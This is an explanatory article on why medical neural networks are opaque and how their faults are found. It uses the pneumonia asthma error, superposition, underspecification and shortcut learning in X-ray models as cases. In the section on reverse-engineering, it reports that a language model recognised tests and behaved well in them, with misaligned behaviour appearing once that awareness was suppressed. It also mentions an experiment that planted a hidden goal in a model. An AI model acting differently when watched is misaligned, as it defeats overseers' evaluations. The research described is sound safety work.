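# Opaque neural networks in medicine: inspecting, debugging and explaining their decisions

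## Medical neural networks and the meaning of opacity

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these until the program's outputs match past examples. In medicine, neural networks read scans, estimate a patient's risk of dying or deteriorating, and propose diagnoses in ordinary language. By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,300 devices that use AI, a category somewhat wider than neural networks. Nearly 80% of them, 1,039 devices, were for radiology, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). A network is opaque when a person who can see its inputs, outputs and even parameters still cannot say why it gave a particular output.

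### The pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh wanted to predict which people with pneumonia could safely recover at home, where care costs far less and patients are usually more comfortable. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) fitted eight kinds of model to the records of 14,199 adults whom American hospitals had treated for pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. Each record listed 46 findings, such as age, asthma and blood pressure, and whether the patient had died. About 11% of the patients had died.

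One of the eight was a rule learner, which Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. It searched the records for rules of the form "if these findings, then this level of risk". One rule classified patients under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 as low risk. A second program then selected the most useful rules. In the 1997 study, the resulting sets contained between 90 and 427 rules, far too many to remember, but a doctor could read any single rule and object to it.

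*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one rule that did call for an objection. The rule learner had concluded from one of the project's datasets that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. (Rich Caruana had worked on the original project.) The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher. A program that used the rule to decide which patients to send home would have chosen some of those who most needed hospital care.

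van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, trace the error to the way the model handled treatment, which was to ignore it. A model of this kind estimates risk under the care that past patients happened to receive, and the project wanted to know the risk under different care. The Pittsburgh researchers knew they were taking a chance here. Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption outright: a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low one at home. For asthma it was false. van Geloven and colleagues find the same gap in QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored the fact that some patients in their data started statins during the follow-up period, so a person may look safe because similar people later took the drug.

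Ordinary testing would not have caught the asthma error. The test patients came from the same hospitals, where people with asthma also went to intensive care and survived, so a model that treated asthma as protective predicted their outcomes correctly.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, and they were strong candidates for a clinical trial. The team reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks certainly had too. Caruana and colleagues list several ways to repair that error, such as deleting the asthma entry or retraining without those patients, but the team worried about errors that nobody had thought of. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy is protective. Anyone can test a network for such an error by changing one entry in a record and watching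 the output, but somebody has to suspect the error first. The team therefore chose logistic regression instead, a model that adds up weighted findings and converts the total into a probability.

Logistic regression had learned the asthma error as well, but because the model was readable, a person could find the weight on asthma and change its sign. A readable model can still mislead someone who takes its numbers as advice. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of PREDICT, a set of equations from New Zealand for cardiovascular risk. For one woman who smokes, the equations yield a five-year risk of 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she does not. The likely reason is that past high blood pressure leads doctors to prescribe the medication and also raises the risk, so the figures are no reason for her to stop taking it. Readability does help people find such errors. When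 Caruana and colleagues later refitted the pneumonia data with a readable model, they found two more suspicious patterns like the asthma one.

### From a record or an image to a probability

The 1997 network is small enough to picture. Its input is 63 numbers between 0 and 1 for each patient (17 of the 46 findings appear in two versions). Age is scaled from 0 for the youngest patient in the training data to 1 for the oldest, and a yes-or-no finding such as asthma becomes 1 or 0. Each of eight "hidden units" multiplies every input by a parameter called a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a smooth curve to get the unit's activation for that patient. A final unit does the same with the eight activations to estimate the probability of death. A common choice of curve is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any total z into a number between 0 and 1. A total of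 0 becomes 0.5, and −2.2 becomes about 0.1.

Training starts from arbitrary weights. The program computes an output for a patient whose outcome is on record, 1 for death and 0 for survival, and measures the gap between the two. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would widen or narrow that gap, and the program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that narrows it. The Pittsburgh network, which had roughly 600 weights, went through its 9,847 training patients 20,000 times, which took about 24 hours on a workstation of the day. The program adjusts the weights only to narrow the gap, and nobody tells it what asthma is or what an intensive care unit does.

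An image classifier receives a chest X-ray as a grid of brightness values, often tens of thousands of them. In a convolutional network, long the usual design for images, the first layer slides small filters across the grid and responds to edges and other changes in brightness. Later layers combine those responses into larger patterns, and the last layer produces a probability for each finding, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. These networks have millions of parameters and can make errors like the asthma one, for instance when a hospital's marker on the film happens to predict the diagnosis.

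Risk models use patient records, as the pneumonia network did. Many newer ones are transformers, networks that take in a sequence of items and calculate how strongly each item should affect the processing of the others. In these models, the sequence is the patient's history of diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes current examples.

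Language models are usually transformers too, but their items are pieces of words. Given a text, they output a probability for every possible next piece. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A language model therefore produces a diagnosis piece by piece, and may not give a probability that the patient has the disease.

### How well a model performs

A probability leads to a decision only once someone sets a threshold. Take eight invented patients, three of whom died:

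| Patient | Estimated risk | Outcome | Flagged at 0.50 | Flagged at 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.92 | died | yes | yes |
| B | 0.71 | survived | yes | yes |
| C | 0.64 | died | yes | yes |
| D | 0.40 | survived | no | yes |
| E | 0.33 | died | no | yes |
| F | 0.20 | survived | no | no |
| G | 0.12 | survived | no | no |
| H | 0.05 | survived | no | no |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. At a threshold of 0.50, sensitivity is two out of three and specificity is four out of five. If the threshold is lowered to 0.30, the model also flags patient E, who has the outcome, and patient D, who does not. Sensitivity rises to three out of three, but specificity falls to three out of five.

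AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. The table contains 15 such pairs, and the patient who died has the higher score in 12 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

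Accuracy can be misleading when most patients survive. Ambrosino and colleagues tuned their rule learner by varying the penalty for labeling as low-risk a patient who then died. With equal penalties for both kinds of error, the rules classified 89.9% of the test patients correctly, the highest accuracy in the study, but they did so by labeling almost everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. With a penalty of 30 to 1, accuracy fell to 44.6%, but the rules labeled only about a third of patients low-risk, and 1% of that group died, which was the level the project's clinicians wanted.

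The Pittsburgh team probably lost little predictive performance by these measures when it shelved the networks in favor of a readable model. Caruana and colleagues do report a wide margin on one dataset, with an AUROC of 0.86 for the networks against 0.77 for logistic regression. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports the same margin in a study of 2,287 patients that counted severe complications and some intensive care admissions as well as deaths. The best network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774, but the rule learner scored 0.851, and logistic regression itself had reached 0.828 with fewer training cases. On the larger dataset of 14,199 patients, the networks led logistic regression by only about 0.02, and the error rates of all eight models in the 1997 study were within one percentage point of each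 other.

A small difference can still matter in practice. At the threshold that Cooper and colleagues examined in 2005, their network had a sensitivity of 93.7% and a specificity of 64.1%. Doctors following its predictions would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, and five of those 394 had a dire outcome. The doctors actually sent 280 home, also with five dire outcomes.

### Why publishing the parameters is not enough

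In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or state hides how its system works. The second is a lack of technical training, since most people can't read code even when they have it. The third comes from scale and from how algorithms learn. A learning algorithm finds a procedure that fits the data, and that procedure may not resemble anything a person would recognise as reasoning.

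Publishing a network's code and parameters removes only the opacity that comes from secrecy. A nurse who cannot program gains little from a file of weights, though a course or a knowledgeable colleague might help. An expert can use the same file to recompute every output exactly and still not understand it, because the file is a list of numbers, none of them labelled with a medical idea. Cooper and colleagues complained in 1997 that it was difficult to inspect a trained network to see what it had learned, or to add medical expertise missing from the data. That network had about 600 weights, while their 2005 model averaged ten networks of 15,104 weights each. A network's builders face much the same difficulty as outsiders with the same files, which is presumably why *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* was released with explanation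 software as well as training code.

A later philosophical paper, *On the opacity of deep neural networks* (2024), divides the third form into opacity of inference and opacity of training. Roughly, opacity of inference means not knowing how a network gets from an input to an output, and opacity of training means not knowing how training produced that network. The asthma rule was clear as an inference, but to learn why training had produced it, someone had to know where hospitals sent their asthma patients, which inspecting the model would not have revealed.

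### Who needs to know what

People want different things from an opaque model. Some want a general account of what it has learned across all patients and whether it will work in another hospital. Others need to debug it by finding and removing a particular fault. Still others only want to know why it gave a particular answer for one patient. The Pittsburgh team could have debugged the asthma error, but they did not go ahead with the model because they lacked a general account of what it had learned.

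Developers spend most of their effort on debugging. Regulators need a general account of how the network behaves, because they approve a device for patients they will never see. Outside auditors need the same account, but they mostly have to build it by looking for faults, often with less access than the developers have. A clinician has to decide whether to follow the output for one patient, perhaps within a few minutes. The patient wants to know the reason for one result and may want grounds to contest it.

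An answer that serves one of these people can be useless to another. Suppose a network rates a 25-year-old with asthma and normal blood tests as safe to send home. An accurate explanation might rank age first, the blood tests second and asthma a distant third. The clinician would see nothing odd, so the fault would stay in the model.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Their example is a program added to a model to write a sentence explaining each output. Because the program is trained on explanations that people wrote, it learns to write similar ones, which may not match the model's computation.

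Suppose the pneumonia network rates an older man with asthma as low-risk, and a program that explains its ratings writes that his oxygen level and blood pressure are reassuring. Most doctors would accept this explanation. But if the network gave the low rating mainly because of the asthma entry, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The faithful explanation, that he is low-risk because he has asthma, sounds absurd, but it would expose the network's fault.

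Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when explanations have legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they point out that an explanation can persuade people whether or not the model was right, and call pursuing plausibility an ethical issue.

Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people, but faithfulness is much harder to measure because nobody can directly observe a model's decision process and compare the explanation with it. Researchers use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) notes that the results of these tests can vary by task or model, and it still counts the validation of faithfulness as an open problem.

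## Why large networks are hard to inspect

One estimate from the 1997 pneumonia network takes roughly 600 multiplications, which a person could check by hand in about ten minutes at one per second. DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network that researchers often train to read chest X-rays, has about 7 million parameters when its last layer covers 14 findings. It performs about 2.9 billion multiplications for one image of 224 by 224 pixels, which would take the same person about 90 years. The network uses each weight about 400 times on average because it slides each filter across the image.

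Language models are much larger. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, has about 32 billion parameters and uses nearly all of them for every piece of text. A short case description and a diagnosis, about 500 pieces in all, would need about 16 trillion multiplications, or half a million years of work by hand. The largest models have trillions of parameters, and Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* includes the Chinese model Kimi K3 among them. Many models of that size use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece, so the amount of arithmetic grows more slowly than the parameter count.

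A program can be large without being opaque. Like a large neural network, a hospital's billing system performs billions of operations, but people wrote it in named parts, so a programmer can study the part that applies discounts and ignore the rest. Someone inspecting DenseNet-121 could similarly find the unit that responds to fluid in the lungs and follow its influence on the output, but only if single units have meanings.

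### Units with several meanings

Early studies of image networks found many units that seemed to have no single meaning. The most famous one responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network that needs to represent more features than it has units stores them as overlapping patterns, each spread across several units. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, such as a pacemaker on an X-ray.

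The smallest example has two units and three features. Suppose the features are a pacemaker, a rib fracture and fluid in the lungs. The activations of the two units are the coordinates of a point on a flat surface, and each feature is an arrow of length 1 from the origin, at 120 degrees to the other two:

- pacemaker: (1, 0)
- fracture: (−0.5, 0.87)
- fluid: (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, their arrows add up. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by that feature's matching coordinate and adding the products. This gives 1 for the feature's own arrow and −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, for either of the others.

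| On the film | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Pacemaker reads | Fracture reads | Fluid reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pacemaker | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Fracture | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Fluid | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Pacemaker and fracture | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer treats negative readings as zero, it identifies any single feature perfectly. With two features, it picks out the right pair at half strength. All three together cancel out and look the same as an empty film. These overlaps do little harm when the features are rare. If each feature appears independently on 1% of films, two or more appear together on only about 3 films in 10,000. The network can therefore fit three features into two units with few errors. Networks with hundreds of units have room for many more arrows that barely interfere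 with one another.

This arrangement makes the network harder to inspect. If unit 1 reads −0.5, the film may show a fracture or fluid. If it reads 0.5, the film may show a pacemaker with either of the other two, or a faint pacemaker alone. Switching the unit off doesn't isolate its role, because this erases the pacemaker and also weakens the readings for fracture and fluid from 1 to 0.75. The meanings belong to the arrows, which the parameter file doesn't list, so researchers train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to look for them.

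Researchers agree on the geometry of superposition but disagree about how much real networks use it. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to publish the example that introduced superposition and now thinks that he and his colleagues misread it. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of units have one main function (counting a unit's positive and negative activations separately), about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that he started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the units in an older model. On his view, most units that appear to mix meanings started with one and extended to related ones. For example, one unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself" as well.

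The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. A companion post from Goodfire gives the essay some support. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), the post reports that removing the weakest 92% of unit activations in one kind of language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The same reply notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the methods work on commercial models whose designs are secret. Naming units also may not be enough to predict what a network will do, because a label summarises only the examples that somebody looked at. Data from a new scanner or an unusual patient may activate the unit for some other reason.

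### No specification to check against

A program that calculates drug doses is written to a specification, such as a rule that the dose should fall when a patient's kidneys are failing, and a tester can check the code against it. The inside of a neural network has no such specification, because training adjusts the network only to bring its outputs closer to recorded outcomes. Suppose an engineer finds a unit halfway through DenseNet-121 that responds both to the edge of the heart and to wires. The unit could be a fault or a useful step towards recognising patients who have had heart surgery, but the engineer has no design to check it against, because nobody decided what the unit was for.

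The engineer can still test a description of the unit. If the unit detects enlarged hearts, its activation should drop when someone digitally shrinks the heart in the image. But a description can pass every test people think of and still leave out part of what the unit does.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team measured progress partly by how closely a sparse autoencoder could reproduce the original network's activations. The error fell, but the team could not say how small it had to be before anyone could claim to understand the network.

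One way around the problem is to plant something in a network and see whether people can find it. The post describes an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a language model and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to identify it. The researchers could then check their colleagues' findings against a known answer, at least for the goal they had planted.

### Equal scores, different networks

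The closest thing to a specification for the network as a whole is its test data, which record the outcomes its outputs should match. Very different networks can match those outcomes equally well.

Suppose that in the training hospitals, every patient with fluid in the lungs had a portable X-ray, which prints a marker on the film, and no other patient did. Of the patients with fluid, 88% had heart failure, against 12% of the rest. A very small network computes

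total = a × fluid + b × marker − 2

and puts the total through the sigmoid curve to estimate the probability of heart failure. Fluid and marker are either both 1 or both 0, so only the sum of a and b affects the result. Any pair of weights that adds up to 4 gives totals of 2 and −2, and therefore estimates of 0.88 and 0.12. No other estimates would fit the data better.

The pair that training reaches depends on the arbitrary starting weights. The two inputs are always equal, so every training step changes a and b by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes.

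| Starting a and b | Final a and b | Estimate for fluid with marker | Estimate for fluid without marker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and −2 | 4 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| −2 and 2 | 0 and 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The three networks give the same answer for every patient in the training hospitals, so no test there could distinguish them. In a hospital whose machines print no marker, the first still works, the second gives inconclusive results for patients with fluid, and the third classifies those patients as low-risk.

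D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. In one of their medical experiments, they trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers used during training. The networks performed almost equally well on ordinary test images, but their results varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

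Underspecification limits what anyone can learn by inspecting a single network. If a hospital retrains its model on the same records, the new model may have the same AUROC but rely on different features, so an accurate account of the old model could be wrong about the new one. In the invented case, anyone can read the two weights and choose the first network, but in DenseNet-121 the information that would separate good versions from bad ones is somewhere among 7 million parameters.

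### Questions that take too long to answer

Doctors can ask some useful questions about a network without interpreting its units. A doctor might ask for the smallest change to a patient's record that would have reversed the output. They might also ask for the smallest set of the patient's findings that fixes the output whatever the other findings are, which is called the smallest sufficient reason. Both questions have exact answers, so in principle a computer could find them by trying every possibility.

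Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard these questions are to answer about different kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

Linear models are the easiest to inspect. For example, a model might give 3 points for low oxygen, 2 for confusion, 2 for age over 80 and 1 for fever, and flag anyone with at least 4 points. A 60-year-old with low oxygen and confusion has 5 points. To find the smallest change that removes the flag, a program starts with the finding that contributes most. Without low oxygen the total drops to 2, so one change is enough. To find the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the fewest findings that guarantee the flag, the program adds findings in the same order. Low oxygen guarantees only 3 points, but adding confusion guarantees 5, so those two findings are enough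 whatever the patient's age and temperature.

A network with hidden layers has no such ranking, because the effect of one finding can depend on all the others. Many modern networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU with two yes-or-no inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a constant of −1 outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical operation AND. A single input with a weight of −1 and a constant of 1 gives NOT. Barceló and colleagues show how to turn any logic circuit into a network by joining such units. A method that quickly answered every question about every network would therefore also quickly answer questions about logic circuits for which nobody knows a fast method.

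Their results fall into a pattern, in which "easy" means that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size:

| Question | Linear models | Decision trees | Multilayer networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the smallest change that reverses the output? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | easy | NP-complete | harder still |
| Is this particular set of findings sufficient? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
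| How many ways of filling in the missing findings give a yes? | #P-complete | easy | #P-complete |

A program can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The coNP-complete problems are similar, except that a program can quickly check a counterexample instead. The #P-complete problems require counting all the solutions, which is probably harder still. Trying every possibility becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. If the 46 findings in the pneumonia records were all yes-or-no, there would be about 1.4 million ways to change five of them and 4.1 billion ways to change ten. An X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels, so it allows far more combinations.

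Finding the smallest sufficient reason is especially hard for networks because it involves two hard steps. A program has to search through the possible sets of findings and, for each set, check that no combination of the remaining findings would change the output. For a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a sequence of questions, the check is easy but the search is still NP-complete. Under further assumptions about the weights and about complexity theory, the paper also proves that finding the smallest change is harder for 36-layer networks than for 6-layer ones.

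These results concern the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. The proofs rely on networks built to be difficult, and a network trained on patient records could be much easier to analyze. Software routinely solves large NP-complete problems in scheduling and chip design. A program that looks for what-if explanations can also stop at a small change without proving that it is the smallest, although the doctor who reads the result should know that a smaller one may exist. Computing time also doesn't measure how well people understand a model. A decision tree with six questions is easy to follow, even though the smallest sufficient reason is hard to compute for large trees.

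Theorists have since extended this kind of analysis. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines when a program can efficiently compute explanations for ensembles, which are models that combine several others. The Pittsburgh team built one in 2005 by averaging ten networks. Other theorists have found that many versions of circuit discovery, the search for a small part of a network that produces one of its behaviours, are also intractable in the worst case. Circuit discovery is central to attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks.

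### How far reverse-engineering has got

For several years, some of the best-equipped teams in AI tried to fully explain neural networks, mostly language models, by identifying their parts and working out how these interact. In late 2025, the front page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, still described it as a surprising fact about language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

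Google DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal in 2025. In a December post, the team said it was disappointed by its own and others' progress, and that near-complete accounts still seemed far out of reach. It listed superposition as one obstacle, particularly when a feature is spread over several layers. Another is that the second models used to untangle features never reproduce the original exactly, and the remaining error shows no sign of disappearing. Models also increasingly work through long exchanges and use other software, so there is more behaviour to explain.

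The post also mentions self-repair. In some networks, when a researcher removes one part to see how the output changes, other parts make up for the loss. This undermines one of the most natural ways to find out what a part does. Suppose that one group of units in an X-ray network detects fluid and a second group takes over when the first is missing. Removing the first group hardly changes the output, so the researcher wrongly concludes that it was unimportant.

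The team now starts from a specific practical problem and tries simple methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where tests of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8% of cases. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post came out, Nanda stressed that the search for near-complete understanding had not helped here. The post is milder, describing ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several, with no call for others to stop.

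Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of networks fully. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that this work has become more urgent, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and people who read only the text may miss what matters. The team is also studying models at other levels of detail, for instance with the method from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which translates activations into sentences.

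Both teams were writing about large language models, and the prospects may be better for the smaller networks that analyze scans. The most optimistic evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier with roughly as many parameters as DenseNet-121. When researchers first studied it, they could interpret almost none of the units in its last layer. Cammarata blames design faults that made the later layers overflow and weak tools that made them look worse than they were. In a redesigned version of the same size, trained on the same data, he counts 99–100% of the units in that layer as easy to interpret. He considers it the first non-trivial network that he mostly understands. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. However, InceptionV1 was trained on everyday photographs, so researchers would still have to try the same changes on a network that analyzes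 X-rays.

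## Finding and repairing faults in a medical network

Suppose a hospital's dosing program gives the full dose of a drug to a patient with failing kidneys. A programmer can rerun the program with the same patient's data, follow the calculation step by step and find the line that reads the kidney result in the wrong unit. Correcting that line fixes the error for every such patient without changing the rest of the program.

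When a neural network misses a collapsed lung, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Its developers still follow steps similar to those for debugging ordinary software: they notice a failure, find the patients it affects, form a hypothesis about the cause, test it by changing the images or the training data, then repair and retest the network. They do nearly all of this from the outside, by watching how the outputs respond. In the best-known cases, the suspected cause was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid medical link to it.

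### Noticing the failure

The dosing error breaks a written rule, but a network's estimate of 0.2 looks the same whether it is right or wrong. To find errors, someone has to compare many estimates with the true diagnoses, and even this may miss a fault if the patients come from the training hospitals, as with the asthma error. The usual solution is external validation, which means testing the network on patients from hospitals or periods that did not supply its training data.

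Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well a network detects pneumonia in X-rays from a hospital system it wasn't trained on. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems, and trained a DenseNet-121 on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from those two places and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

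The network's AUROC of 0.931 was itself misleading. The labels recorded pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. AUROC is calculated from pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three-quarters of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so knowing the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. A trivial model that used only the hospital scored 0.861. The network scored 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone.

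Medical networks still commonly perform worse in external validation, when they are tested on data from new sources. A systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), reports that specificity fell by up to 24% in these tests, though sensitivity stayed above 85% in most of them.

A network can also pass external validation while using a shortcut, if the shortcut works in both the training and the external data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of COVID-19 detector that many teams published early in the pandemic. The positive X-rays came mostly from figures in scientific papers and the negative ones from a single American hospital, so differences between the two sources predicted the diagnosis. On outside data the networks lost half of their predictive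 performance. Some of the remaining half also came from shortcuts, because networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, and either could predict COVID-19 in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of the disease.

### Finding the patients it affects

A programmer who finds a faulty line in a dosing program can tell from the code which patients it affects. The developers of a neural network usually have to find the affected patients before they know what the fault is. The network's average score doesn't help much, because good results on a large group of easy cases can hide failures in a small group.

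*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. A DenseNet-121 detected collapsed lungs in a public set of chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.87. When a radiologist reviewed its mistakes, many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one, so the network was worse at finding the untreated cases, where the patient's life may depend on the diagnosis. The overall figure mostly reflected patients who had already been treated, because 80% of the cases had drains.

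Reviewing errors this way relies on a person spotting the pattern, and rare groups are easy to miss. The alternative is to list the important groups in advance and label them all. This revealed that a hip fracture network with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% had a sensitivity of only 90.0% for subtle fractures. But labelling takes a lot of expert time, and it misses any group that nobody thought to list.

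Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic search. For every collapsed lung, they took the activations just before the network's final output. They used a standard clustering program to group similar patients, then compared the clusters' error rates. In the high-error cluster, 17% of patients had drains, versus 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would probably have noticed the drains. The same method failed to separate the known subgroups in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

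*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason why searching a network's activations for groups of errors can fail. Training tends to make a network discard variation that doesn't help it predict the label. If a badly adjusted scanner blurs some images, the network may make more errors on them without their activations forming a distinct group. The argument applies less to shortcuts, which do help predict the label. In Zech and colleagues' data, for example, the activations varied more with the hospital than with pneumonia.

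Hospital records could help define the groups, but they are often incomplete. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that most repair methods need the groups to be known in advance, and proposes a way to search for them when the records are missing.

### Guessing the cause

In ordinary software, an error message often gives the line where the program failed. A neural network may instead fail because of how a hospital works, and developers may need to visit the hospital, or at least look at many of its images, to guess the cause.

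Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. A network also sorted 6,254 Mount Sinai images by whether they came from the emergency department or the inpatient wards, without an error. The researchers found out why only after inspecting the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a network built for one hospital could have used the scanner as a shortcut.

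Sometimes researchers cannot find the cue a network relies on. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to recognise patients' self-reported race from X-rays, a task radiologists generally believe to be impossible. The networks achieved an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99 on outside datasets. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which carry information about bone density, made little difference. In most cases the networks did almost as well with one-ninth of the image as with the whole. Blurring and filtering did not isolate the cue either, so a developer would not know what to remove.

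The result may not extend to every kind of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart. Their predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well between institutions and seemed to rely on known differences between the patient groups. But Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues found in *Bias in vital signs?* (2025) that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

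A network that can recognise race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained many chest X-ray networks and measured how much demographic information their activations contained. Networks with more of this information tended to have error rates that differed more between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in networks that decide whether an X-ray is normal. Shortcuts are therefore a plausible cause of the differences, but a correlation across networks cannot establish whether any particular network uses them.

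*RoentMod* (2025) reports signs of another shortcut, in which networks trained to detect many conditions at once use one condition in an image as evidence for another.

### Changing the image

A programmer can test a suspected fault by changing the line of code and running the program again, but with a network it is usually easier to change the suspect feature in the input.

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a network that had European approval as a medical device for recognising melanoma. Surgeons often mark suspicious moles with violet ink, so the network might have learned to treat ink as a sign of cancer. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 23 of them melanomas, before and after drawing on the skin. The network wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 harmless moles without ink and 58 with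 it, but only 3 when the researchers cropped the marked photographs down to the lesion. Since the lesions were the same each time, differences between patients could not explain the increase with ink.

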